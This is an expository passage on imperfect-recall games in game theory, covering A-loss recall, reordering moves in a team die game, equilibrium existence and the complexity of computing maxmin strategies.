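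The same argument gives a general method, which splits every information set into groups of points with the same record, solves the resulting perfect-recall game by backward induction, and discards the instructions that the plan never uses. At most one group from each original information set remains in use, so the plan never contains two different moves for the same set. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* proves that the original and split games have the same pure realisation plans. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) uses this to compute best responses. Since some pure strategy is optimal, considering only pure strategies does not lower the best payoff.

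The 3-SAT player lacks this property. They forget which variables came up before, and because chance determined which ones did, knowing their own strategy does not help them recover that information.

Reordering the moves can sometimes give a game A-loss recall. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) describes a team, Alice and Bob, who each choose heads or tails after the roll of a three-sided die marked 0, 1 and 2. They win if their choices match on an even roll or differ on an odd one. Alice learns only whether the roll is 2, and Bob learns nothing. If we treat the team as a single player who moves first as Alice and then as Bob, it forgets whether the roll was 2, so it does not have A-loss recall. But neither Alice nor Bob sees the other's choice, so Bob can move first without changing the product of their choice probabilities. The team then forgets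 only Bob's choice, which is its own move, so it has A-loss recall. In either order, it can win with probability 2/3.

One can check in polynomial time whether such a reordering exists. Gimbert and colleagues also show that every game without absent-mindedness is equivalent to a game with A-loss recall, though the equivalent game may be exponentially larger.

A-loss recall helps less against an opponent, because an equilibrium may not exist, as in the penalty game. According to *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, a two-player game with A-loss recall has an equilibrium exactly when its perfect-recall version has one that prescribes the same behaviour at all the points the player cannot tell apart in the original game. The penalty game fails this condition because a kicker with perfect memory has to follow left with left and right with right.

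Finding the best guaranteed payoff is also NP-hard for a player with A-loss recall, and that payoff can be irrational. In a game from the 2020 paper by Gimbert and colleagues, player 1 makes two choices but has forgotten the first when making the second, and player 2 then chooses without seeing either. With one set of payoffs, player 1's expected payoff is 2xyz + (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z), where x and y are probabilities set by player 1 and z is set by player 2. The best guarantee is 6 − 4√2, or about 0.34, at x = y = √2 − 1.

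If a player has perfect recall and the opponent has A-loss recall, the player can still compute its best guaranteed payoff in polynomial time. The opponent's best responses do as well as they would with perfect recall, so the player can treat the opponent as having perfect recall and solve the sequence-form linear program.
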